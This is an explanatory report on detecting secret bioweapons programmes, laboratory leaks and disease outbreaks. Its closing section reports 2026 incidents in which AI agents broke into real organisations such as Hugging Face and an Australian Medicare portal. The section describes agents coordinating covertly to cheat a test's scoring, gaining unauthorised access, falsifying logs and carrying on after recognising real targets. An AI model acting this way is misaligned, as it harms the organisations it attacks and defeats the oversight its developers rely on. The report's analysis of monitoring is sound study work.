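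The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after it was exposed. In September 1992 the American and British governments said that it was still running, and Russia signed a statement promising access to its military laboratories. Talks about that access collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Western governments had more success at Biopreparat's plants, where they offered aid for conversion to civilian work. The aid also gave foreigners access, which let them confirm that the conversion was real.

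### Iraq's missing growth media

Iraq's programme was much smaller. Smithson estimates that it had about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. Iraq restarted it in 1983, after an earlier attempt had faltered, and relied heavily on foreign suppliers. In 1988 it bought about 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, from a British company, with the Ministry of Health as the official customer. Hospitals use growth media to diagnose infections, so only the size of the order looked odd, as with the thousands of castor beans in the Cologne ricin plot. Companies in other countries sold Iraq equipment, but each knew only about its own orders.

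After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraqi officials said they had done only defensive research, but they had secretly destroyed their biological weapons and invented a civilian purpose for Al Hakam, the main production plant. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to account for all the growth media and equipment Iraq had acquired, and grew more suspicious of Al Hakam. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* says that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth media and that monitors found 22 tonnes unused, which left about 20 tonnes unexplained. Down To Earth's 1995 news report *Unveiling the horrors* put the unexplained amount at 17 tonnes.

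On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but denied putting any agent into weapons, according to UNSCOM's chronology. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then gave the inspectors a large collection of documents. By October UNSCOM could report that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and prepared them for use, as *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden* recounts. Kamel's defection therefore helped reveal the weapons, but the inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that the programme existed.

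Iraq filled its biological weapons before the war began in January 1991, at least two years after it bought the growth media. If anyone had compared the 1988 order with what Iraqi hospitals needed, foreign governments would have had ample warning. That opportunity was temporary, because Iraq developed a way to make its own growth media when it had difficulty importing them in 1990.

Inspectors found it harder to show that Iraq had no biological weapons left. UNSCOM (1999) said it could not verify that Iraq's biological declaration was complete. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved* quotes a US intelligence estimate that Iraq might have made two to four times as much of some agents as it claimed. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because they believed Iraq still had such weapons, but found no stockpiles.

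### How long each programme stayed hidden

| | Soviet Union | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Programme expanded or restarted | End of 1971 | 1983 |
| First senior defection | October 1989 | August 1995 |
| First official admission | January 1992 | July 1995 |
| Time from start to admission | About 20 years | About 12 years |

Both programmes drew some suspicion during that time. Before the Gulf War, for example, American and British commanders feared Iraqi anthrax enough to vaccinate many of their troops. The table therefore shows how long each government could deny its programme, which matters because suspicion alone seldom justifies sanctions or a military strike.

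Both admissions also followed unusual upheavals. The Soviet Union had just broken up, and Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspectors. The Soviets learned about Japan's wartime biological programme by capturing its headquarters and scientists. If a government never suffers such a collapse or defeat, its programme may never be discovered, so 12 and 20 years could understate how long a secret programme usually lasts. Soviet military records on biological weapons remain closed, and most of what historians know about the Soviet programme comes from Biopreparat's scientists, who had little access to the highest decisions.

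### The signatures of a state programme

A state programme produces more signatures than a lone attacker does, but few of them reveal its purpose.

| Signature | Who can detect it | How it worked in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Suppliers, customs officials, inspectors | Exposed Iraq. The Soviet Union obtained most of what it needed at home |
| Facilities | Satellite analysts, inspectors | Photographs of the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk showed bunkers but gave no sign of the weapons factories inside |
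| Scientific publications | Specialists who follow the field | Suggested genetic engineering in the Soviet Union but did not prove a weapons programme |
| Military units and unusual security | Satellite analysts, eavesdroppers, informants | Helped Americans to identify some Soviet military sites |
| Defectors | Intelligence officers, inspectors | Revealed the scale of the Soviet programme and helped to expose Iraq's filled weapons |

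A secret weapons programme can also show up as a gap in published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. A similar gap in biology would be harder to notice, because the biology literature is far larger now than the fission literature was in 1942. Gaps also appear when researchers drop a subject because their funding has ended.

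Inspectors can check several of these signatures against each other, such as an import record against the contents of a warehouse, or a laboratory's equipment against its stated work. The National Academies' *Countering Bioterrorism* (2002) gives special importance to human sources, because they can tell a harmful use of biotechnology from a beneficial one.

False alarms are easier to manage when monitoring facilities than when monitoring the population, because a country has far fewer large biological facilities than people. Suppose a country has 10,000 such facilities, ten of which make weapons, and satellite and trade data flag half of those ten and 5 per cent of the rest. Inspectors would have about 505 sites to visit, including five that make weapons. If the government let them in, they could finish in a few years.

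### When the suspect runs the monitoring

Population monitoring usually relies on a government to look for threats among its own people, but in a state weapons programme the threat comes from the government itself. The Soviet Union and Iraq both watched their citizens closely, and this surveillance helped keep their weapons programmes secret. The KGB guarded the Soviet weapons complex and spied constantly on its workers, while official propaganda praised citizens who reported disloyalty. From 1987, Iraq's weapons researchers reported to the Special Security Organization, one of Saddam Hussein's security agencies. In 1991 they had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed their work.

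A High-tech Panopticon in the Soviet Union would have recorded Biopreparat's weapons work in great detail. Software might have flagged the laboratories within minutes, but the officer reviewing the footage would have found that the scientists had permission to be there and were following government orders. The Ministry of Justice had special judges and lawyers for any case involving the programme. The officer would have reported only people who planned to tell a foreigner about it, so better monitoring might have prevented the defections that exposed Biopreparat.

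Other governments could use the recordings only if the suspect state shared them, and that state could leave out its military laboratories. An international body could run the cameras instead, but all governments would have to let it into their most secret sites. States that refuse ordinary inspections are unlikely to accept that. Bostrom also thinks stronger domestic control could just as plausibly make conflict between states worse.

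### Reaching the people inside

However, governments need people to build weapons, and foreign intelligence services can reach some of them. Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel all worked for highly secretive states, and each left with information that no satellite could have provided. Staff also travel abroad. In August 1988, two members of Iraq's programme attended a British conference on anthrax, hoping to meet scientists from Britain's biodefence institute. The head of the Iraqi programme's research team had earned her doctorate in Britain.

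However, these three men came forward on their own, and only after their governments had made the weapons. If the Soviet programme employed an average of half its 65,000 staff between 1971 and 1989, they worked for more than half a million person-years before the first senior defection. Most of them knew too little to expose the programme, so the chance of exposure depends on how many knew a great deal. If 100 people know enough, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of telling a foreign government in any year, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 63 per cent. With only ten such people, it falls to about 10 per cent. If domestic monitoring deterred or caught four out of five potential informants in the group of 100, the chance would fall from 63 to about 18 per cent.

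Human sources can also invent things. Before the 2003 invasion, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim was false, but the US government repeated it to the UN Security Council. UNSCOM's figures for growth media were more dependable because inspectors could check them against invoices and warehouse stocks.

Data about ordinary people can also reveal secret state activity. In 2018 a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used telephone and travel records, some bought on Russia's black market, to identify security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned. Several had training in chemistry or medicine. Russia denied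 involvement.

A similar search of movement data could show that hundreds of microbiologists travel every day to a building officially listed as a furniture warehouse. This would be population monitoring, carried out from abroad on data covering millions of people, so it weakens the claim that such monitoring is useless against states. But the Strava map mostly revealed ordinary bases, and the Navalny investigation identified suspects only after the poisoning. Movement data can help to find a site, but inspectors or an insider would usually still have to establish what happens there.

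### Accusations and inspections today

The US State Department (2025) has separate biological weapons entries for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia in its April compliance report. It says North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). On China, it describes military research on biology and toxins that uses AI and has potential weapons applications, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The claim about China is much weaker, because plenty of research on vaccines and toxins also has potential military uses.

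All four countries belong to the convention and have denied violating it. When the State Department published an earlier edition, the Russian foreign ministry complained of its "lack of any conclusive evidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes because much of the evidence is secret. American suspicions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s were largely correct, but those about Iraq in 2002 were not. Leitenberg says Moscow spent decades accusing the United States of using biological weapons and that every accusation was a fabrication. He also points to a 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. Two years later, Putin had neither withdrawn nor explained the remark.

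The convention gives its members no routine way to check compliance. They spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider verification and other ways of strengthening the treaty. In September 2025 President Trump promised an AI system for verifying compliance. As of November 2026, the convention bound 189 countries but still had no independent inspection body, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

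Much of the recent work is preparatory. Lopez Conte (2026) reports in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research has held discussions on how science could support the convention, covering subjects from scientific advice to practical tools. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and risks from AI.

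Inspectors under the convention would probably have less power than UNSCOM had in Iraq. UNSCOM could make surprise visits, and Iraq had been defeated and wanted relief from sanctions, but it still took about four years to get Iraq to admit to a programme of some 500 people. Inspectors under the convention would depend on the cooperation of governments that had not lost a war and could limit what the inspectors saw.

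## Laboratory accident records and disease surveillance

Unlike people who run a secret weapons programme, people involved in a laboratory accident have no harmful plan to hide, and they may not know that anything has gone wrong. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught smallpox and died. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) reports that she worked one floor above a laboratory that handled the virus and seems never to have gone inside. Nobody has established how the virus reached her, and film of her last weeks at work would probably have shown only her normal duties.

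### What the registers count

No government or international body keeps a complete worldwide register of laboratory accidents, so researchers compile their own lists. Manheim and Lewis found 71 events between 1975 and 2016 by searching news stories, books, official reports and journal articles. They included events involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections that health workers caught from patients. The list includes some deliberate acts, such as the 2001 anthrax letters, as well as accidents. The search was not systematic and the table has errors, including an entry that classes smallpox as a bacterium, so the list is more useful as a guide to individual cases than as a basis for statistics.

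Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) used a stricter method in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. Two researchers independently searched a medical database and several biosafety sites for reports in English, Chinese and German, and a third checked the results. The 94 reports they kept, out of 164 found, described 309 infections among laboratory staff and students, eight of them fatal. More than half were salmonella infections, many from a single American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. In a separate list, the researchers recorded 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got out of containment. In 12 of those, it left the laboratory altogether.

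Some governments require laboratories to report accidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) summarises seven years of compulsory Canadian reports. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives figures for reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists leaks going back to 1901.

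| Record | Coverage | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Lewis | Worldwide, 1975–2016 | 71 accidental and deliberate events |
| Blacksell and colleagues | Worldwide, 2000–2021 | 309 infections and 16 escapes |
| Dhawan and colleagues | Worldwide, 1901–2024 | 70 leaks, 56 of which infected people in the community |
| Reports to the CDC | United States, 2004–2010 | 639 reported releases, 11 of which involved infections |
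| Canadian register | Canada, 2016–2022 | 928 reported events, 361 of them confirmed exposures |

A release may expose nobody, and most exposures do not cause an infection, so the totals can't be added together or used to rank countries. None of the 11 infections reported to the CDC killed anyone or spread to another person.

### Why so many accidents go unrecorded

A worker who reports an accident may get the blame even after following every rule. The laboratory may lose funding, and the government that pays for it may face embarrassment. Fear of these consequences can delay or prevent a report. An earlier review of published medical papers contained only three of the 71 events that Manheim and Lewis found.

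Before an anonymous survey in Belgium, the public knew of three laboratory infections in the country. Respondents described another 74 to 95 over about five years, at least 19 of them with more dangerous pathogens such as tuberculosis or rabies. On those figures, the public record held only 3 to 4 per cent of the infections. The survey relied on people's memories and covered hospital as well as research laboratories, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere.

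Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections over almost 22 years, but the country's compulsory register had three confirmed infections in 2023 alone, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in the worldwide review. It does a great deal of research, but its journals, reporting rules and freedom-of-information laws also make its accidents easier to find, so it can look more dangerous than countries that keep less careful records.

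Compulsory reporting still depends on somebody noticing the accident. Manheim and Lewis describe routine blood tests that found antibodies in laboratory workers who had never felt ill and didn't know they had been infected. Blacksell and colleagues excluded studies based on such tests, so their count leaves out many infections without symptoms. Laboratory infections also look deadlier than they are, because a death is much more likely than a mild case to be reported in a journal or newspaper.

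### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk that belonged to the secret Soviet weapons programme. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues worked out the date 15 years later in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the medical records, so they interviewed families, read gravestones and collected pathologists' notes. They then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days that week, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south from the compound.

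Five patients from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, and those classes began on 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. Sheep and cattle also died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 km away.

The first known patient fell ill on 4 April, and sheep in one of the villages began dying the next day. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax in people on 11 April, nine days after the release. The cases listed by Meselson and colleagues include at least 21 people who had died by the end of that day. But at least 27 of the 66 who eventually died had not yet fallen ill, so prompt treatment of everyone downwind might still have saved many of them.

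Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, so help went to the wrong places. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and disinfected their kitchens, while officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. A vaccination campaign did cover much of the affected district, but it started only in mid-April.

People at the compound could have given a much earlier warning. Manheim and Lewis, relying on Ken Alibek's memoir, say that workers had removed a filter for cleaning and that it was not put back because of a misunderstanding. Dhawan and colleagues report that senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell city officials. Meselson and colleagues could not establish the cause themselves. In May 1992, 13 years after the accident, a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted military work was responsible.

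### SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing

The 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, left samples of the virus in many laboratories. In August of that year, a doctoral student in Singapore caught it while working on West Nile virus. *Recent Singapore SARS case a laboratory accident* (Senio, 2003) reports that the student had been in the laboratory three and a half days before he fell ill. He had no reason to think he was handling SARS virus. An expert panel found that it had contaminated West Nile samples there, according to CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection in Singapore Patient*.

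In December a researcher in Taiwan found a leaking bag of waste from his SARS experiments. He was in a hurry to catch a flight, cleaned up badly without proper protection, and flew to a conference in Singapore. Health officials in Taiwan and Singapore traced 84 contacts of the student and at least 74 of the researcher. Neither man infected anyone else.

The Beijing outbreak the following spring did spread. CDC's *Four Possible SARS Cases Reported in China* (2004) gives the dates for the first patients.

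- **7–22 March 2004.** A 26-year-old graduate student works at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing.
- **25 March.** She develops a fever while visiting her home province, Anhui.
- **29 March.** A Beijing hospital admits her with pneumonia, and a 20-year-old nurse looks after her until 2 April.
- **5 April.** The nurse falls ill. The student's mother, who has also cared for her, falls ill three days later.
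- **19 April.** The mother dies.
- **22 April.** A blood test identifies the nurse as a possible SARS case.
- **23 April.** Officials close the institute.

Doctors took four weeks from the student's first symptoms to suspect SARS, and they suspected it in the nurse first. The authorities then quickly quarantined hundreds of people, and by 18 May the outbreak seemed to be over after nine cases, as CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported.

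Two other workers at the institute had suffered similar illnesses in early February, and later tests found SARS antibodies in their blood, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement reprinted by Infection Control Today (2004). All four infected workers had used the same general laboratory, where nobody was known to handle live SARS virus. Colleagues had brought in virus that they believed they had killed, but they had not tested whether the treatment worked. The WHO thought this virus was the most likely source of the infections, though it could not rule out others.

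### Lanzhou, 2019

The leak in the Chinese city of Lanzhou infected far more people and took longer to discover. From late July to August 2019, a factory that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, which failed to kill Brucella bacteria in its waste gas. The wind carried the bacteria to a nearby veterinary research institute and surrounding neighbourhoods. Brucella causes brucellosis, which people usually catch from livestock and which often resembles flu.

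The first infections at the institute became known in November, and by December 181 people there had tested positive. A year later, the city had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 positive, about 15 per cent. Dhawan and colleagues say that officials reported no deaths, but that the full extent of the outbreak is unclear because limited data have been published. Blacksell and colleagues list the leak separately from their main count, as an escape. It infected 34 times as many people as all the cases in that count combined.

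| Release | Likely exposure | Disease identified | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | 2 April 1979 | 11 April 1979 | 9 days |
| Beijing, the graduate student | 7–22 March 2004 | 22 April 2004 | 31 to 46 days |
| Lanzhou | Late July to August 2019 | November 2019 | About 2 to 4 months |

Inhaled anthrax kills within days, so hospitals in Sverdlovsk soon saw a cluster of deaths. The Beijing student had pneumonia, which has many causes, and some infected people in Lanzhou had no symptoms. A pathogen that causes only mild illness at first could therefore spread for a long time before a doctor orders the right test.

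### The origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Dhawan and colleagues report that the WHO's scientific advisory group considers a jump from animals the best-supported explanation. The group says it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it did not get all the information it asked for. The first recognised cases were in Wuhan, a city with a market that sold live wild animals and with laboratories that studied related coronaviruses. Samples from the market, including some from stalls linked to wildlife, contained the virus, but infected animals or infected people could have left it there. Researchers have not identified the animal that might have passed it on. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.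 The FBI and the Department of Energy had also favoured a laboratory origin, while several other agencies had leaned towards a natural one, with low confidence.

Dhawan and colleagues propose a checklist for judging whether an outbreak came from a laboratory. Its 33 indicators come from seven past outbreaks and include an unusual strain, an unexpected location and earlier safety problems nearby. Each of the seven outbreaks showed 13 to 19 of them. But they had no comparison group of natural outbreaks, so the list has the same weakness as the checklists of terrorist warning signs. An official cover-up, for example, can also follow a natural outbreak. They present the indicators as a way to generate hypotheses, not to establish an outbreak's origin.

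### What cameras in a laboratory could catch

Cameras and access logs would help most with accidents that somebody noticed but did not report. Software trained on the safety rules could have flagged the Taiwanese researcher as he cleaned up the leak without protective equipment, and his managers could then have kept him off the flight. A stock-control system could have warned the Lanzhou factory that its disinfectant had expired, without filming anyone.

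Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of the infections they found to procedural errors. Cameras would not prevent all of these, because the category includes poor training and mishandled samples as well as visible mistakes such as sniffing a dish of bacteria. In another 9 per cent, investigators knew of the infection but could not find its cause.

Cameras would have helped much less in Singapore and Beijing, where people were mistaken about what a sample contained and followed the routine for a harmless or different one. In 2004 researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax they believed was dead, and discovered their mistake when 49 died. Around the same time, a company sent thousands of laboratories test kits that contained the influenza strain behind the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless one. Film of the staff opening those kits would have shown them doing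 their jobs correctly. Nobody is known to have caught the virus.

Equipment can also fail out of sight. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a damaged waste pipe at a research and vaccine site in Pirbright, England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. People at the site had known for some time that the pipes were in poor condition, so an engineer with authority to close the site would have been more useful than a camera.

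False alarms matter less here than in a search for terrorists, because laboratories can follow them up without accusing anyone. Manheim and Lewis say that American laboratories report hundreds of possible releases a year and that about 1 per cent lead to an infection. If cameras flagged 300 breaches and three of the workers had caught something, the laboratories could ask all 300 to check their temperature and report any symptoms for a few weeks. Regular blood tests could pick up some infections from breaches that the cameras missed.

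Most of this requires monitoring only the few people who work with dangerous pathogens. Monitoring the public becomes useful once doctors have identified a case and need to know whom the patient has met. Investigators in Beijing found 188 close contacts of the nurse alone. In 2009, after an American researcher died of plague he had caught in his laboratory, doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 92 people, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. The High-tech Panopticon could list a patient's contacts in minutes, including strangers on a train whom the patient could never name. Against a fast-spreading disease, this might save many lives. But in Beijing it would have gone unused for the four weeks before anyone knew there was an outbreak.

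### Looking for the disease

Disease surveillance suits accidents better because it involves looking for a pathogen or illness, not suspicious behaviour. Its oldest form is a doctor noticing something odd and reporting it. This is cheap and covers every place with a clinic, but it depends on the doctor asking the right questions. After the Beijing outbreak, the WHO urged health workers to ask patients with serious respiratory infections about their jobs and about sick relatives. If the hospital had known that its pneumonia patient had just left a virology institute, it might have tested her for SARS in March.

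Animals can give an early warning too. In Sverdlovsk, a veterinary laboratory received its first samples from dead livestock on 6 April, five days before tests on human patients confirmed anthrax. If the veterinary and medical services had shared their findings, doctors might have known sooner what to look for.

Wastewater testing works even if no one sees a doctor. Infected people shed many kinds of virus into the sewers, so one sample can represent a whole town. Most programmes test only for particular known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares them with sequences from known organisms. The software can also look for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week, as those from a spreading infection would.

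Viruses that infect people are hard to detect in sewage because almost all the genetic material there comes from other sources, mostly bacteria. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm et al., 2025) estimated how much would come from the COVID-19 virus in a week when 1 per cent of local people caught it. The estimates ranged from about 0.4 to 240 fragments per billion, depending on whose samples and laboratory methods were used.

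That range greatly affects the cost. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 viral fragments to be confident it has detected the virus, and sequencing costs $1,000 per billion fragments. It would spend about $400 per sample with the best method and about $250,000 with the worst. Detecting the virus when only 0.01 per cent of people caught it that week would cost roughly a hundred times more. Grimm and colleagues found that a technique for concentrating the genetic material of known respiratory viruses could cut the yearly cost more than twentyfold, but it might not work on a truly unfamiliar virus.

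Even so, disease surveillance costs far less than the Panopticon. The US national wastewater programme, which mostly runs targeted tests, reportedly received about $125 million a year before the government proposed a large cut in 2025. At Bostrom's figure of $140 a person, watching the whole US population would cost about $48 billion a year, about 380 times as much.

### How late the alarm comes

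All these methods can detect an outbreak only after enough people are infected. If an outbreak starts with one person and the number of infections doubles every d days, it reaches N infections after d × log₂(N) days. The table uses invented thresholds.

| Infections needed for an alarm | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 days | 40 days |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 60 days |
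| 10,000 | 40 days | 80 days |

If infections double every three days, a system that needs 1,000 infections to detect an outbreak reacts about ten days sooner than one that needs 10,000. A ten-day delay to collect, sequence and check the samples matters just as much, because the 1,000 infections will have become 10,000 by the time anyone sees the result. A programme with a limited budget might gain more from delivering results faster than from sequencing more fragments.

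Low coverage delays detection in the same way. If the outbreak spreads evenly across a country and only a tenth of the population lives where somebody samples the sewage, the total number of infections must be ten times higher before the system detects enough of them, which takes another ten days. If the outbreak begins in a region with no sampling, the delay could be longer. Something similar happened in Britain in 2007, when officials missed an infected farm, thought the foot-and-mouth outbreak was over and lifted restrictions. The disease reappeared in September.

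An early alarm also helps only if the government responds quickly. If infections double every three days, a government that spends six days arguing about whether the signal is real faces 4,000 infections instead of 1,000. The authorities in Beijing had more time to respond to SARS, because patients seldom passed it on before they were ill. A virus that spread before symptoms appeared would be much harder to contain at the same number of cases.

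Disease surveillance detects infections no matter who released the pathogen, so it can also pick up attacks that left no useful trace in anyone's behaviour, though only once people are infected. A deliberate release that infected thousands of people at once might be detected sooner, but by then far more people would be ill or about to become ill.

Disease surveillance also works poorly for agents that do not spread between people. The anthrax released in Sverdlovsk infected its victims in a single day and did not spread from them to others. The United States has tried to detect such releases directly with BioWatch, a network of air samplers that it began installing in cities in 2003. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that none of the network's 149 detections of targeted organisms had come from an attack. Most of the detections probably came from harmless relatives of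 those organisms, or from the organisms living naturally in the soil.

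## Incidents and tests involving autonomous AI systems

Disease surveillance can detect an infection whether or not anyone spread it deliberately. An AI system can also cause unintended harm, but it infects no one, so the evidence has to come from computer records. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running commands. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations without permission. The people who started them had given them lawful work, such as a security test or a question about health spending, so cameras would have shown employees doing their jobs.

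### Where an AI agent leaves traces

The developer usually has the fullest record. Its logs can include every command an agent ran and the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The organisation under attack has its own network logs, and companies whose services the agent used may hold other records. When agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, each company involved could see only part of the attack. The agents kept stolen credentials in an account on another firm's storage service and ran commands through a program that a customer was hosting at Modal, which rents out computing power.

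Payments and identity checks can also leave traces. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the model Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the address. It tried and failed several ways to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that let it sign up. A phone or payment company might have noticed the failed attempts, but many ordinary customers also have payments refused.

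An agent that needs a person's help has to contact that person, who may report it. Agents also need computers to run on, which use electricity and cost money. Companies that scan users' conversations would have found little in the 2026 incidents, because no user had asked for anything harmful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700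 of them joined an attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could pass by cheating.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected it earlier that week. The company's software used language models to sort through security records and connected several warning signs. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were.

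*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The earliest actions took place on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face could not have seen them at the time. The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems lasted from 11 to 13 July.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies compared their records and concluded that they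 were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### The warnings OpenAI already had

The attack on Hugging Face surprised OpenAI, but its employees had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a security test, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it.

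A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled a shared internal service. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board, and security tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

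OpenAI had two weeks between the first alert and the intrusion. Cameras in its offices would have recorded staff deciding to let an authorised test continue. Someone watching would have needed to understand the test better than the staff did to see that this was a mistake.

The agents sent about 550 messages and files an hour from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July. At 30 seconds each, five people reading around the clock could have kept up, so volume was not the main obstacle either. Understanding the messages would have been harder, because the agents used a lot of jargon. The full transcripts were also so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

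OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones none of its models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks, some of which may be impossible, made up only 198 of the test's 898, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Once enough failed attempts had identified such tasks, a company could monitor the agents working on them more closely.

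OpenAI also says that it offers customers software that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, and that this software would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiment itself, and the software still needs to be tested on harmless runs, just as checklists of terrorist warning signs need to be tested on harmless people.

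Logs can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not change the logs its monitors ultimately see, but the outside investigators did not set out to check this claim. An investigator would want a copy of the logs that the agents could not access.

### Breaches that the victims did not notice

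OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

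Neither of the two organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of programs. PyPI's security system automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had run it, including one at a security company that checks packages for harmful code. The removal limited the damage but did not reveal that an AI system was responsible.

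The models' written reasoning contained warnings that nobody read in time. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Such monitoring would depend on models continuing to write down what they are about to do.

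News of the Australian case took longer to reach the people affected. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no individual patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent viewed unpublished material such as aggregate statistics and internal file names.

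OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not tell the government until 10 September, and said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. The total delay was 84 days, according to the Australian prime minister (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

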